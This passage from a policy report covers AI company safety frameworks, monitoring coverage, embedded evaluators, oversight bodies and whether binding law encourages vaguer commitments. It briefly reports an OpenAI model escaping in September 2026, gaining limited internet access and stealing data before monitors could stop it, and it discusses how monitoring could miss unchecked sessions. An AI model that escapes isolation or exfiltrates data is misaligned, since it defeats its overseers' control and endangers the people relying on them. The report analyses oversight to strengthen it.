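The experts use their own judgement and choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Some also take sides in the wider debate. The institute itself campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Averaging the seven grades limits any one reviewer's influence, but the result is still informed opinion rather than an audit.

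The reviewers' objection that "detection is not prevention" applies to both interpretability and readable reasoning. The escape of an OpenAI model in September 2026 partly supports this objection, because the monitors raised the alarm quickly but the model had already gained limited internet access. A quick alarm could not have reversed a two-minute data theft, so a developer also needs effective isolation. The institute recommends that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection, and that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

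### Letting evaluators inside

Outsiders can check much more when a company gives them inside access. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring that they could not have found from a system card. The Code's outside evaluators and the firm that reviews Anthropic's compliance have narrower tasks.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company but for an outside organisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Both pledges are voluntary, and their value depends on the access the companies grant.

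Suppose a company reports monitoring 98% of its internal agent sessions. A useful embedded evaluator would draw a random sample from the company's full record of sessions and check how many a monitor had examined. The evaluator would also look at what the other 2% had in common, and might stage misbehaviour to see whether anyone responded. If the company chose the sample, or left evaluations out of the record, the evaluator could confirm the 98% and still miss the most dangerous work. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish may also be unable to tell anyone about a problem they find.

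| Who checks | What they can see | What they have to take on trust | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Published frameworks, reports from employees, and whatever an investigation uncovers | Everyday monitoring, unless someone reports a problem | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Office | Full frameworks, model reports and samples from evaluations | Most internal monitoring, unless it requests more | Request information, gain access to models or recall them |
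| Outside evaluators under the EU code | A released model and its reasoning, if available | How the company monitors its own use of the model | Publish findings |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents and survey answers | Whether the company's account is accurate | Publish grades |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially logs, staff and unreleased models | Anything the company leaves out | Depends on their agreement with the company |

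### Do companies promise less when promises bind them?

California's law gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. If one developer promised to monitor 95% of its internal agent sessions and managed 90%, it would have broken its framework and could be fined. If a second developer promised "appropriate" monitoring and covered 10%, the state would have to prove that 10% was inappropriate, which is much harder, so the company that monitors less would face less legal risk.

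Some changes since the law passed fit this prediction. xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonest answers in June 2026, and OpenAI put its detailed monitoring requirements in blog posts instead of the framework it wrote for the law. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

But the timing does not prove that the law was the cause. OpenAI introduced its competitor clause in April 2025, five months before California enacted the law. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised was in frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its pause pledge. Competition would push companies towards looser promises even without a fine.

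Regulation also seems to have led companies to write more. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Microsoft cited the new laws when it added loss of control to the risks it tracks. The EU code makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess and requires measurable risk tiers for each risk.

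On this evidence, the laws have probably made frameworks cover more risks, but may have discouraged companies from making promises that outsiders could easily check. The EU code is less exposed to this problem because it sets some duties, such as giving outside evaluators access to chains of thought, that a signatory cannot avoid by writing a vaguer framework. California could reduce the problem by requiring large developers to publish a few standard figures, including the share of internal activity they monitor. A company would then have to disclose low coverage even if it had made no promise about coverage.
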